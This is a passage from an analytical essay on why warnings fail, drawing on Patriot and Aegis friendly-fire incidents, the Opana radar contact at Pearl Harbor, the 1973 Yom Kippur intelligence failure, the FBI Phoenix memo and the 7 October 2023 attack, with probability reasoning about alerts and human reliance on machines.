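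The Navy's scepticism had limits. The same brief quotes a 1991 training manual that warned sailors about faulty IFF equipment but told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A sailor who followed this instruction could doubt the equipment and still treat the lack of a correct reply as evidence of hostility.

The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine affects how crews use similar machines, but it can't show which doctrine is safer, because Army batteries in Iraq faced missiles that arrived within minutes, while the Vincennes was fighting boats beside a civilian air route. The Navy's approach also failed to prevent friendly fire. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes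 the shootdown and a related near miss to many issues, some systemic.

Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon bought the software. Contractors usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fixed the requirements, designed and built the system, and tested it with its users near the end, when major changes had become too expensive. If a crew then found a confusing display or a dangerous setting, the military was likely to field the system anyway and train people to work around the problem.

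Ding's best evidence on Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems. Jaffe argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. Without it, sailors had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, often during combat. The Vincennes crew made the mistake that such a display should make less likely. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering one.

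Government auditors found that Aegis tests were unrealistic because crews could work out roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come. The auditors did their interviews before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, so hindsight can't explain their criticism. Ding notes that the official investigation of the shootdown mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

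Ding points out that Patriot's IFF problems were well known, and that earlier tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither fixed that problem nor taught operators about it. He also describes how, in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had lost timing precision after running for too long without a restart. Engineers had written a correction but hadn't treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to leave the system running. Of these cases, this one is closest to the fourth failure, in which the machine gives no usable alert. Better vigilance at the console would have done little to prevent it.

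This explanation is convincing for particular defects but less so for accidents in general. Ding studied three accidents and one success. The accidents involved software that contractors had developed by the waterfall method. The success was a planning tool, used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, that Air Force developers had improved continuously. The tool scheduled flights and did not identify targets, and Ding acknowledges that its failures would have had different consequences. Many systems that the Pentagon bought by the waterfall method never shot down a friendly aircraft, so the method alone can't explain which ones did.

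Ding also disagrees less with Kahn and colleagues than it appears. Hawley, whose work both use, blames both the Army's training and the waterfall process of software development. Poor software misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and Army doctrine was to trust the software. Retraining crews would not narrow the software's broad criteria, and crews would still have to catch some mistakes made by better software.

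Comparing armies that used the same equipment does little to separate the two explanations. In 2003, four other countries fielded 22 Patriot batteries alongside the Americans' 40, and American units carried out both shootdowns. But if every battery had been equally likely to make the error, the chance that American units made both errors would have been about 42%.

### What accident records can't show about rates

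The Patriot figures are unusually good for a war, but the rate of friendly fire still depends heavily on the denominator. Two of eleven Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were mistakes. Those two shootdowns occurred over 41,000 sorties, which puts the risk to a pilot on one flight at about one in 20,000. Ding's figure of 25% counts three friendly-fire incidents among twelve engagements, but one of the three was an American F-16 attacking a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

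The underlying rates are also very uncertain because there were only two shootdowns. If we assume the sorties were independent and equally exposed, the 95% confidence interval for the risk per sortie runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The interval for the share of engagements that were mistakes runs from about 2% to 52%. The real uncertainty is larger, since commanders changed the firing procedure between the two shootdowns and many sorties may never have come near a Patriot battery.

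The records are least informative about how often people follow a machine when it is wrong, which is the rate that matters most for automation bias. If Patriot computers classified twenty friendly aircraft as missiles during the war and crews held fire on eighteen, the crews caught 90% of the errors, but if the computers made only the two errors that led to shootdowns, the crews caught none. Investigators reconstruct the shots that killed people, but a crew that correctly ignores a false symbol may leave no evidence. Hawley mentions anecdotal close calls from 1991, and Ding describes pilots who were afraid because Patriot radars locked on to them so often. Both accounts suggest that some errors did no harm, but neither gives a count.

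## Inquiries into Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and 11 September

Petrov and the Patriot crews had a few minutes to judge an alert on their own screens. Warnings of war usually pass through more hands and take longer, and governments have traced them most thoroughly after surprise attacks. The joint congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor held hearings on 70 days, took some 15,000 pages of testimony and drew on seven earlier investigations. With such records, we can often identify the desk where a particular warning stopped.

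### The radar contact at Opana Point

On the morning of 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were running an Army radar at Opana Point in northern Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but the truck taking them to breakfast hadn't come, so they left the set on. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, Lockard recalls that an echo appeared at about 7:02, so large that he first suspected a fault. He decided it was a flight of aircraft 136 miles out, and the two men phoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. They had detected the first wave of the Japanese attack, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser puts at 183 planes.

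The centre was almost empty because the soldiers who plotted radar reports had gone to breakfast. The switchboard operator said nobody was there, then left his post against regulations and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had been assigned to the centre only once before. Lockard told Tyler it was the largest group he had ever seen on the radar. Tyler told him not to worry about it and phoned nobody. Tyler estimated that the call came at about 7:20, some 35 minutes before the bombing began.

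Tyler thought the aircraft were friendly. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he says he had heard a radio station on his way to work in the night and took it as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. He also thought the aircraft might belong to the Navy, which kept its movements secret. About a dozen B-17s were on their way, so the guess was sensible, but he couldn't check it. A dozen bombers should have produced a much smaller echo than Lockard described. Tyler was too inexperienced with radar to know that, and he didn't tell Lockard what he thought the planes were.

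The warning stopped with Tyler, who also had no procedure for passing it on. He told the commission that he had not known his duties and that no controller was on duty. In an Associated Press story reposted by Radomes (1999), he adds that he had no instructions for an unusual radar report, and that the centre did not yet have the Navy, Marine and civilian staff who would know the schedules of incoming planes. Tyler was untrained, and he would have phoned a major, who was at home in bed, only if the call had alarmed him.

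Tyler agreed under questioning that nothing was ready that morning, so half an hour's notice would not have been enough to get many fighters into the air. But ships' crews could have used the time to man their guns and close watertight doors.

The Navy had a separate warning. At about 6:40 the destroyer USS Ward attacked a small submarine near the harbour entrance and reported the attack. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, received the report about an hour later. He testified that he waited for confirmation because there had been so many false submarine reports. The Navy did not tell the Army. False submarine sightings and flights of friendly bombers were both ordinary events, but both explanations were much less likely to be true on the same morning, and nobody had both reports in time to notice.

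### Two reports in Southern Command

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the fast day of Yom Kippur. Egypt had begun what looked like a large exercise beside the Suez Canal on 1 October. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, who tracked Egyptian forces for Israel's Southern Command, believed the exercise was cover for an attack. On 1 October and again on 3 October, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia did not forward them to military intelligence headquarters, where the official view was that Egypt was only exercising.

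They probably would not have changed minds at headquarters. The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli government's inquiry, found that the research staff there had already received numerous warning reports and had explained them away. The staff held to "the conception", the Israeli name for the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who ran signals intelligence, told the commission that there had been enough information but that it "did not achieve its effect" (Cohen, 2014, *Israel had enough info to prepare for 1973 Yom Kippur war*). American analysts made the same mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence* quotes a US post-mortem of December 1973 that called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions starkly wrong.

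Recent experience had strengthened the Israeli belief. In May 1973 the chief of staff, General David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation in response to an Egyptian build-up, although the head of military intelligence, General Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and the measures cost tens of millions of dollars. Historians disagree about whether Egypt seriously meant to attack that spring, but at the time Zeira seemed to have been right. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that Zeira later defended himself by arguing that, after exercises in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, an officer who sees troops massing a fourth time takes it for a drill.

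Three harmless build-ups are weak evidence about a fourth. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, would put the chance of war at (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. Under the cost rule given earlier, mobilising is then worthwhile if it would avert a loss more than four times the cost of a needless mobilisation. Even if Zeira was right that war was improbable, Israel should have called up some of its reserves. The commission reasoned similarly when it found that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

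Elazar had waited partly because Zeira had promised the army enough notice to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. It also found that the promise had left the army without a detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The warning came at about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack and said the attack would start at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

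### Listening devices that were switched off

Much of the leaders' confidence rested on secret listening devices that Israel had planted in Egypt. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that the devices helped show in May 1973 that the Egyptian build-up was a drill. After that, senior officials expected them to give at least 48 hours' notice of a war. But that summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment, and Zeira, the only person who could authorise the use of the devices, kept them off most of the time to protect them.

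Menachem Digli, who headed intelligence collection, testified that he asked Zeira to turn the devices on two or three times a day in the week before the war. Zeira refused, but his superiors believed the devices were already running. When Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked on 5 October whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on Egyptian lines, Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." Elazar later told Ben-Porat that he had taken the lack of intelligence from the devices to mean everything was all right.

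This is an extreme omission error. Suppose Elazar had put the chance of war at 10% and believed that the devices would detect nine in ten coming attacks and never give a false alarm. Their silence should then have lowered his estimate to about 1% if they were working, but left it at 10% if they were off.

Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that Zeira told the commission his criterion for turning the devices on was "a situation of uncertainty". For most of the week he was not uncertain. His rule let the person whose judgement most needed checking decide whether to check it, and made a check less likely the more confident he was.

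Accounts differ on what the devices would have picked up. Zeira says they ran for more than nine hours from the Thursday night and picked up nothing significant, while a former commander of the unit that operated them says this was only a technical test. Noam Shapira, a signals intelligence officer in the war, thinks they would have added nothing. He may be right, because Egypt told so few people about the attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know of it two days beforehand. If the devices could have detected only one attack in five, then even if they had been on and picked up nothing, that would have lowered Elazar's 10% estimate only to about 8%. The leaders were mistaken about whether the devices were on, and had probably overrated what the devices could detect.

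Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), considers confusion over the devices the missing explanation for Israel's failure to mobilise despite its wealth of information. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled his superiors but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off and preferred a war in which the Arab states attacked first. Dayan testified that he had been certain they were on. He had strong reason to say so, but Raz's case seems to rest largely on Dayan's motives, which are weak evidence of what he knew.

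### The Phoenix memo

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo suggesting a coordinated effort by Osama bin Laden to send students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to contact the schools, consult other intelligence agencies and consider seeking visa data. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) traces how staff handled the memo, using invented first names for most of them.

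| Date in 2001 | Who had the memo | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10–27 July | Phoenix office | Took 17 days from the memo's date to put it on the FBI's computer system |
| 30 July | An assistant at headquarters | Assigned it to "Ellen", who worked in a unit covering other Islamist groups |
| 30 July–7 August | "Ellen" | Read it, agreed that "Jane" in the Bin Laden unit would take it, and closed her own task |
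| 7 August | "Jane" | Emailed it to "Lynn", an analyst in another office, and planned research of her own |
| August | "Lynn" | Read it as background and did not reply |
| August | "Jay", on New York's Bin Laden squad | Read it, thought the theory unfounded, and told neither Phoenix nor headquarters |

At headquarters the memo went no further than Jane, who had stuck a to-do list on her copy. She doubted the link to bin Laden but meant to look into it, and more urgent threats took up her time until 11 September. In New York it went no further than Jay, who rejected it. Two of the four failures therefore affected the same memo, since Jay dismissed it and Jane left it in a queue.

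Williams had named eight people as recipients. Three of them read the memo before the attacks, and none of the three was a supervisor. The computer system notified only the person assigned a task, so the others would have had to search for their own names to find the memo. Ellen closed her task because her unit chief wanted tasks closed promptly, and noted "no action at this time". To anyone checking the system, the matter would have looked finished. Although his text asked for comments, Williams's request to New York was marked for reading only, and by FBI custom such requests needed no answer.

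The memo was not a warning in the sense used here. Williams had no information about a specific plot, marked the memo "routine" and expected a review to take at least a couple of months. He was thinking of graduates who would get jobs in aviation and then plant bombs or sabotage aircraft, not of hijackers flying the planes. The inspector general's staff concluded that the FBI should have analysed and shared the memo, but could not say that doing so would have uncovered the plot.

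### Wohlstetter on signals and noise

The FBI had other reports about aircraft and terrorism. In 1998 an intelligence agency told the FBI's New York office of an alleged plan to fly an explosive-laden plane from Libya into the World Trade Center. The same year an FBI pilot in Oklahoma noticed large numbers of Middle Eastern men taking flying lessons. Nobody analysed these reports together with Williams's memo.

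Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), still the best-known study of a warning failure, calls a clue to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around it noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and officials could see that war was close. But much of what they saw suggested an attack on Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter argued that they failed to anticipate Pearl Harbor because the relevant signals were buried in noise, and because people notice the signals that fit what they already expect.

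Noise in her sense includes true reports. Lockard testified that on other mornings the radar usually showed plenty of activity after 7 a.m., such as patrols, training flights and the Clipper flying boat. These accurate echoes made another echo look ordinary.

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite argued that Wohlstetter overstated the quality of the signals. He compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned the target and approximate date of a Japanese attack and the Navy prepared an ambush. In his view, officials in 1941 mainly lacked good evidence. If Levite is right, better sorting of the signals would not have revealed the target in advance, but it could still have helped on the morning of the attack, when the radar contact and the submarine were both good evidence.

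### Betts on the cost of every remedy

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders who must interpret it in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. He thought decision-makers caused the worst failures more often than the people who collected or analysed the information.

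Betts then examined the usual remedies and found a drawback in each. More sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, which lead people to pay less attention. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the enemy. If several teams give competing assessments, leaders may choose the one they like or end up more confused. An official devil's advocate, such as the office Israel created after 1973, can become a ritual that everyone ignores. He thought reforms could bring modest improvements, but that governments would have to tolerate some disasters.

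The May 1973 mobilisation supports his argument. Elazar mobilised as a precaution, which was expensive, and then found caution harder to justify in October. The argument is also useful even if warning doesn't improve, because an army that will sometimes be surprised needs a plan for it. The Agranat Commission found that Israel had not worked one out.

Any particular failure may still have been avoidable. Lowering the threshold for a warning adds false alarms, but better information need not. Telling Elazar that the devices were off would have taken almost no effort. It would also have been easy to provide a list of planes due on 7 December, with a number to ring about any others. Delivering the Phoenix memo to everyone named on it would have been a greater burden, because supervisors already had dozens of such messages to read each day.

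### Delivery and interpretation

These examples are the main evidence against accounts, such as Betts's, that mostly blame interpretation. Siman-Tov's documents never reached the people who would have interpreted them, and Williams's supervisors at headquarters hadn't seen his memo. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* reports another case. Zvi Zamir, who headed Israel's foreign intelligence service, testified that officials had kept important information from Prime Minister Golda Meir because they didn't want to give her an incomplete report.

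Still, people's beliefs affect which information they pass on. Gedalia withheld documents that contradicted the view at headquarters, and Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, describes an intelligence officer reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. After the war, Ben-Porat looked for raw reports that could have disproved the conception. He told Bar (2024), in *7 October*, that analysts had never filed most of them because they had judged them unreliable. Anyone who later consulted the files would therefore have found them consistent with the conception.

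Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study of the attack of 7 October 2023, say that most warning failures combine faulty assumptions, analytical mistakes, obstacles to delivery and policymakers' blindness. That description fits 1973 well but Opana less well, because Tyler had no theory of Japanese strategy to defend and needed someone he could consult.

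### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at reconstructing the route a warning took, especially when documents and computer logs survive. FBI records confirm who opened the Phoenix memo and when. Memory is less dependable. The Monmouth Timeline notes that accounts conflict over whether Lockard or Elliott phoned Fort Shafter, and each man testified that the other made the call. Both agree that the message got through.

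Judging how clear a warning looked at the time is harder, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Wohlstetter similarly observed that after the attack on Pearl Harbor, everyone could see which signals had mattered. A reader today sees the words "civil aviation" in Williams's memo and thinks of hijacked airliners, but Jane had no particular reason to make that connection.

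Inquiries also start from attacks, so they seldom count similar warnings that no attack followed. Without that count, nobody can say how well such warnings predict attacks. If analysts could find a memo as worrying as Williams's before nine attacks in ten, but also in nine quiet summers in ten, such a memo would not help them predict an attack. The unit that first received Williams's memo read 30 to 45 messages a day, according to its chief. That comes to 900 to 1,350 messages over the thirty working days before the attacks, and the inspector general's staff did not report how many of them raised suspicions that came to nothing.

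The 1973 record contains some evidence of the missing figure. Zeira testified that Ashraf Marwan, the Egyptian source behind the final warning, was known for predicting wars that did not happen. An officer who had discounted Marwan's earlier warnings would have been right each time, and an inquiry that looked only at October would have missed those correct judgments.

Erik Dahl tried to correct for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing attacks that succeeded with attacks that officials prevented. He found that broad warnings were common in both groups. When officials prevented an attack, they also had specific information about it, and leaders were willing to listen. His comparison is better evidence than failures alone, but every case involved a real enemy plan, so it cannot show how often officials received specific, convincing warnings of attacks that nobody was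 planning.

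## 7 October 2023: an alert model, SIM cards and an unread email

Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel by surprise on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the surprise attack of 1973. Early that morning its fighters broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. This time much of the evidence before the attack came from machines. Israeli agencies tracked phones in Gaza, intercepted signals and watched the fence through remote cameras. They had also reportedly built a model to warn of a raid.

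No inquiry with the standing of the Agranat Commission has examined the failure. The army published its own investigations in early 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary soon afterwards. A team of retired officers under General Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to the news agency JNS. Ynetnews reports that the team found many investigators lacked expertise and that key inquiries focused too narrowly on particular hours. Much of the remaining detail comes from Israeli journalists quoting unnamed officers, some of whom have their own conduct to defend.

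### The alert model

The Times of Israel's *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7* summarises claims by former intelligence officials about a neglected warning system, which Israel's Channel 12 broadcast in July 2024. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, built the system after the 2014 Gaza war with the Shin Bet and the Gaza Division, the formation that guards the border. It combined signals intelligence on the operatives involved in a possible attack, its time and its place. If enough warning elements appeared together, the system would warn staff that Hamas was about to invade.

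The former officials said the system rarely malfunctioned under Unit 8200's previous commander but was neglected under Brigadier General Yossi Sariel. "Most of the time it didn't work and they didn't care," one said. Sariel reportedly tried to shut it down because it was hard to run and maintain, until an officer objected that this would be unfair to people living near the border. The army defended Sariel's professionalism and conceded that the unit was part of the failure, but its quoted reply did not address the claim of neglect.

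*'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024) describes a model that may be the same one. Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, had developed it with the Gaza Division, Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet. Its most important indicator was the phones of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. Analysts assumed that before a raid the Nukhba would enter tunnels leading towards the fence and their phone signals would disappear.

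During the night, Southern Command's intelligence officer, Colonel A., asked Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet about the phones. Both told him the phones were still in range, so the model showed no raid. At around 3 a.m. the head of Southern Command, General Yaron Finkelman, heard that the Nukhba had not disappeared. This was true but of little use, because Hamas told most of its fighters about the attack only at about 4 a.m., during prayers. They then crossed the border above ground with their phones.

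The phones seem to have reassured people, which makes this an example of the fourth failure, silence taken for safety. But it is only a partial example of an omission error, because Colonel A. checked instead of simply waiting for a machine. He told Finkelman that Hamas seemed more alert than usual and that he didn't understand why. An indicators model can also be a checklist that officers complete by hand, and Ilnai doesn't explain how much of this one was automatic.

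The phone evidence deserved less weight than it got. Suppose an officer put the chance of a raid at 5% and thought the phones would go out of range before nine raids in ten, and at no other time. Finding them in range would lower the chance to about 0.5%. But if half of all raids would go above ground, or start so soon after the order that the phones would still be in range, and the nine-in-ten rate applied only to the other half, the chance would fall only to about 2.8%.

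The army's investigation also found that Unit 8200 had chosen for years to follow senior Hamas leaders and did not actively track junior commanders or fighters, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. This raises doubts about what the two agencies could see. The assurance about the Nukhba therefore rested on the Shin Bet's coverage, on a small sample of phones, or on something the investigators missed.

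The Egyptian site صدى البلد's *ليلة العمى* ("Night of Blindness") summarises a November 2026 investigation by the Israeli journalist Avi Issacharoff, which reported that one of Military Intelligence's main collection and warning systems was down that night. Officers in Unit 8200 discovered the failure at about 11:22 p.m. and told Finkelman and others, but no technician was at the base, and the one on call was hard to reach on a Friday night. He set out at 3:15 a.m., and the system was not working again until 5:30. Officials who knew about the breakdown could discount the system's silence, but others did not know and were in the same position as Israel's leaders in 1973, who thought their listening devices were on.

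It is unclear whether this was the system that Channel 12 described. If it was, better maintenance might have made no difference, because a working model would also have shown the phones in range. The claim of neglect matters more if Channel 12's system used other signals. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, since it comes from unnamed former officials speaking to a single broadcaster.

### The night, hour by hour

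The Jerusalem Post and Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* give the most detailed timelines, and both draw on the army's investigations. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* adds signs which Israeli security officials had kept secret until 4 November 2026. The accounts differ on some times by about half an hour.

| Time | What happened | How officers explained it or responded |
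|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | The Shin Bet sees Israeli SIM cards coming on in Gaza and tells Military Intelligence by WhatsApp | This happens every few weeks |
| Around midnight | Intelligence indicates that Hamas has activated the emergency command centre of its military chief, Mohammed Deif | Hamas fears an Israeli assassination; Finkelman plans a full assessment for 10 a.m. |
| After midnight | More unusual activity, then an irregularity in Hamas's rocket units | Hamas is making routine checks |
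| 2:30 a.m. | Southern Command and the Shin Bet are still discussing the signs | Finkelman brings the assessment forward to 3 a.m. |
| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet alerts other agencies to the SIM cards | Senior intelligence officers think the signs don't justify even the lowest formal alert |
| 4 a.m. | The chief of staff, General Herzi Halevi, confers with Finkelman and the operations chief, General Oded Basiuk | Halevi orders more drone surveillance but no general alert |
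| 4:15–5:40 a.m. | Finkelman recalls his commanders | He recalls brigade commanders but lets battalion commanders stay on leave |
| 6:29 a.m. | Hamas fires a mass of rockets and invades | |

Hamas had bought the SIM cards so its fighters could use Israeli networks in operations inside Israel. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), the Shin Bet saw 45 cards gradually come on between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Its agents dismissed them because a similar number had come on in the same period a year earlier. In its 3:03 a.m. message, the Shin Bet nevertheless told other agencies that the cards and other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity".

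Ilnai reports instead that far more cards came on than in the past, and over a wider area. The disagreement matters because 45 cards would mean little if a similar number had come on before an ordinary week, but much more if the number was unprecedented. Early press claims were much higher. The Jewish Press (2024) relayed a Channel 14 report that a thousand fighters had switched cards at midnight and that Halevi had known immediately, which the army's spokesman called "a false accusation".

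The other signs now public include Deif and other commanders going underground, operatives uncovering rocket-launching shafts, and preparations in anti-tank units. Israeli officers had an explanation for most of these signs. Details had leaked from a cabinet meeting the week before, suggesting that Israel was considering killing Hamas leaders in Gaza, so Hamas might be preparing for that. The army diverted a drone from the West Bank to find out whether Deif was in his bunker, but couldn't confirm it. Some Shin Bet officials thought the bunker might offer a chance to kill him.

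Fabian writes that no single sign seemed significant but the combination was unusual. Suppose an attack comes on one night in a thousand, and each of five signs is three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance of an attack to about 0.3%, while five independent signs raise it to about 20%. But a single cause, such as fear of assassination, could have sent commanders underground and put the rocket and anti-tank units on alert on the same night. Those signs together would then raise the chance of an attack little more than one of them would. Fear of assassination explains the SIM cards less well, since Hamas did not need Israeli phone networks to hide from Israel.

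Officers also had signs that Hamas was keeping to its routine, and some of their checks that night gave them reason to dismiss a warning sign, so their judgement was not absurd. Even so, the army's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. In Fabian's more cautious account of this finding, top officers might have raised the alert for a limited attack, but not for a war.

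### Who knew, and why the soldiers slept

Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, was on holiday. An aide told him about the signs after 3 a.m., and he did not join the consultations. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that nobody told the Air Force about the SIM cards, even though other commanders were asking it for drones and higher air-defence readiness. The officers who received these requests therefore had little reason to treat them as urgent. Halevi's order for extra drone surveillance was one of several that nobody carried out.

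Even simple orders, such as those to move aircraft, are hard to trace. Ynetnews says the Air Force moved an attack helicopter closer to Gaza that night. Israel National News, relaying Channel 12's account of a revised army investigation, reports that a decision to transfer helicopters was reversed. The Jerusalem Post says middle-ranking officers scheduled an aircraft transfer for about 8 a.m., which turned out to be ninety minutes after the invasion began.

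The army sent a summary to the work phones of the military secretaries to the prime minister and defence minister, but nobody checked that they had read it. In Israel National News' *From 3:55 to 6:40 a.m* (2026), Avi Gil, the prime minister's military secretary, recalls that the first alert came at 3:55 and that he called Benjamin Netanyahu at 6:29. Netanyahu and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, have both said they might have advised more defensive steps if someone had woken them. They have an interest in saying so, but without an acknowledgement the army couldn't have known whether the warning had reached either of them.

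Senior intelligence officers thought the signs justified heightened readiness and perhaps a small reinforcement. But Halevi and Finkelman left the alert level unchanged for the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, of whom 157 died that day. One reason was the fear that if Hamas saw tanks moving or aircraft taking off, it might realise that Israel could track its SIM cards. Finkelman gave instructions to be readier without being more visible, and commanders kept the warning signs from soldiers, also to protect the source.

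Under the rule used earlier, losing a valuable source counts as a harm of responding to a false alarm. But this source existed largely to give early warning of a raid, so protecting it by not preparing for a raid defeated much of its purpose. Hamas would also have had difficulty seeing some responses, such as waking soldiers inside their posts. The army's investigators concluded that troops could have been readier without compromising sources.

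Visible preparations might even have been better. JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7* reports that senior officers believe Hamas would not have attacked that day if the whole sector had been on high alert, though nobody can test this claim.

The SIM-card alert mostly failed in the second way, because commanders up to the chief of staff heard about it and accepted an innocent explanation. It failed in the third way for the Air Force and the political leaders, because it reached them too late or not at all.

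### Jericho Wall and Sergeant V.

Israeli intelligence had known for years that Hamas was planning an invasion. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* traces a plan to overrun the Gaza Division and attack nearby towns, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. Intelligence officers found a conceptual version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. In Southern Command's worst-case scenario, Hamas would cross the border at six to eight points with several dozen fighters, but on 7 October thousands of attackers crossed at 117 points.

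Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas wanted to build, not something it was ready to do. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. Ynetnews also reports that Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan in July 2022, but that nothing followed. Some officers who reviewed the plan in the final year didn't know that its core dated from 2018, so they couldn't tell how long Hamas had been working on it. Halevi said he had not heard of the plan until late October 2023.

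Sergeant V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, argued from Hamas's training exercises that its forces could already carry out the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which she compared her message to a blast of the shofar, a ram's horn, and wrote that "the hour is ripe to warn the nation". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "imaginary" and the exercises "showmanship". Her information never reached Southern Command. Three weeks before the attack, a detailed Unit 8200 report on the same exercises also went to the division's intelligence staff but not to Southern Command's.

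V.'s email meets even Proctor's strict definition of a warning, because she addressed officers responsible for dealing with the threat and tried to make them act. The division's intelligence officer dismissed it, which is the second failure. His dismissal led to the third, because Southern Command never had the chance to judge the email.

She did not predict a date, however, so her warning was a better reason to station more troops at the border than to wake them on a particular night. Some officers at Southern Command defend the division by saying that hers was one of a great many reports. But warnings like hers were apparently rare, since testimony to a later army review indicated that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted the plan was ready for use. The defence would be stronger if other analysts had often made similar claims and proved wrong.

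In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to question its belief that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with that belief.

### The lookouts' reports

The lookouts at the Nahal Oz post, all women soldiers, watched the fence through cameras and reported unusual Hamas activity in the months before the attack. Amit Yerushalmi, who left the army about a month before the war, told a civilian inquiry that around 30 pickup trucks of armed men drove along the fence three times a day, about 300 metres away, and stopped at every position. "We reported everything," she said. Eyal Eshel, whose daughter Roni died at Nahal Oz, says nobody analysed the lookouts' reports.

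Ilnai's sources in Southern Command disagree. They say the reports arrived and that analysts took them seriously but saw no change in Hamas's routine. One source says the division commander had seen the trucks himself. Hamas had sent one truck at first, then ten, and eventually 30 every morning, until everyone was used to them.

Eshel's account implies that the lookouts' reports were lost, while the officers' account implies that they were dismissed. The story about the trucks fits dismissal better and suggests how the mistake could have happened. An analyst who compared each morning's convoy with the previous week's might never have seen a change worth reporting, even as the number of trucks grew thirtyfold. A comparison with the number a year earlier would have made the growth obvious.

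Even so, the trucks alone were weak evidence that an attack was coming the next day. Convoys had run daily for months, so another on 6 October would not have set that day apart.

### The email nobody opened

On 6 October, with the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah due to begin that evening, Unit 8200 staff emailed a warning instead of telephoning, and apparently nobody opened it, JNS reports, citing Channel 12. The warning concerned the activation of part of a "highly significant" weapon system in northern Gaza. Unit 8200 had also noticed Hamas emptying warehouses. Under army procedure, the warning should have put the whole border sector on high alert, as a similar one had about six weeks earlier. The division, Southern Command and the chief of staff did not include it in their assessments. In its quoted response, the army referred to its investigations in general terms and neither confirmed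 nor denied that the email had gone unread.

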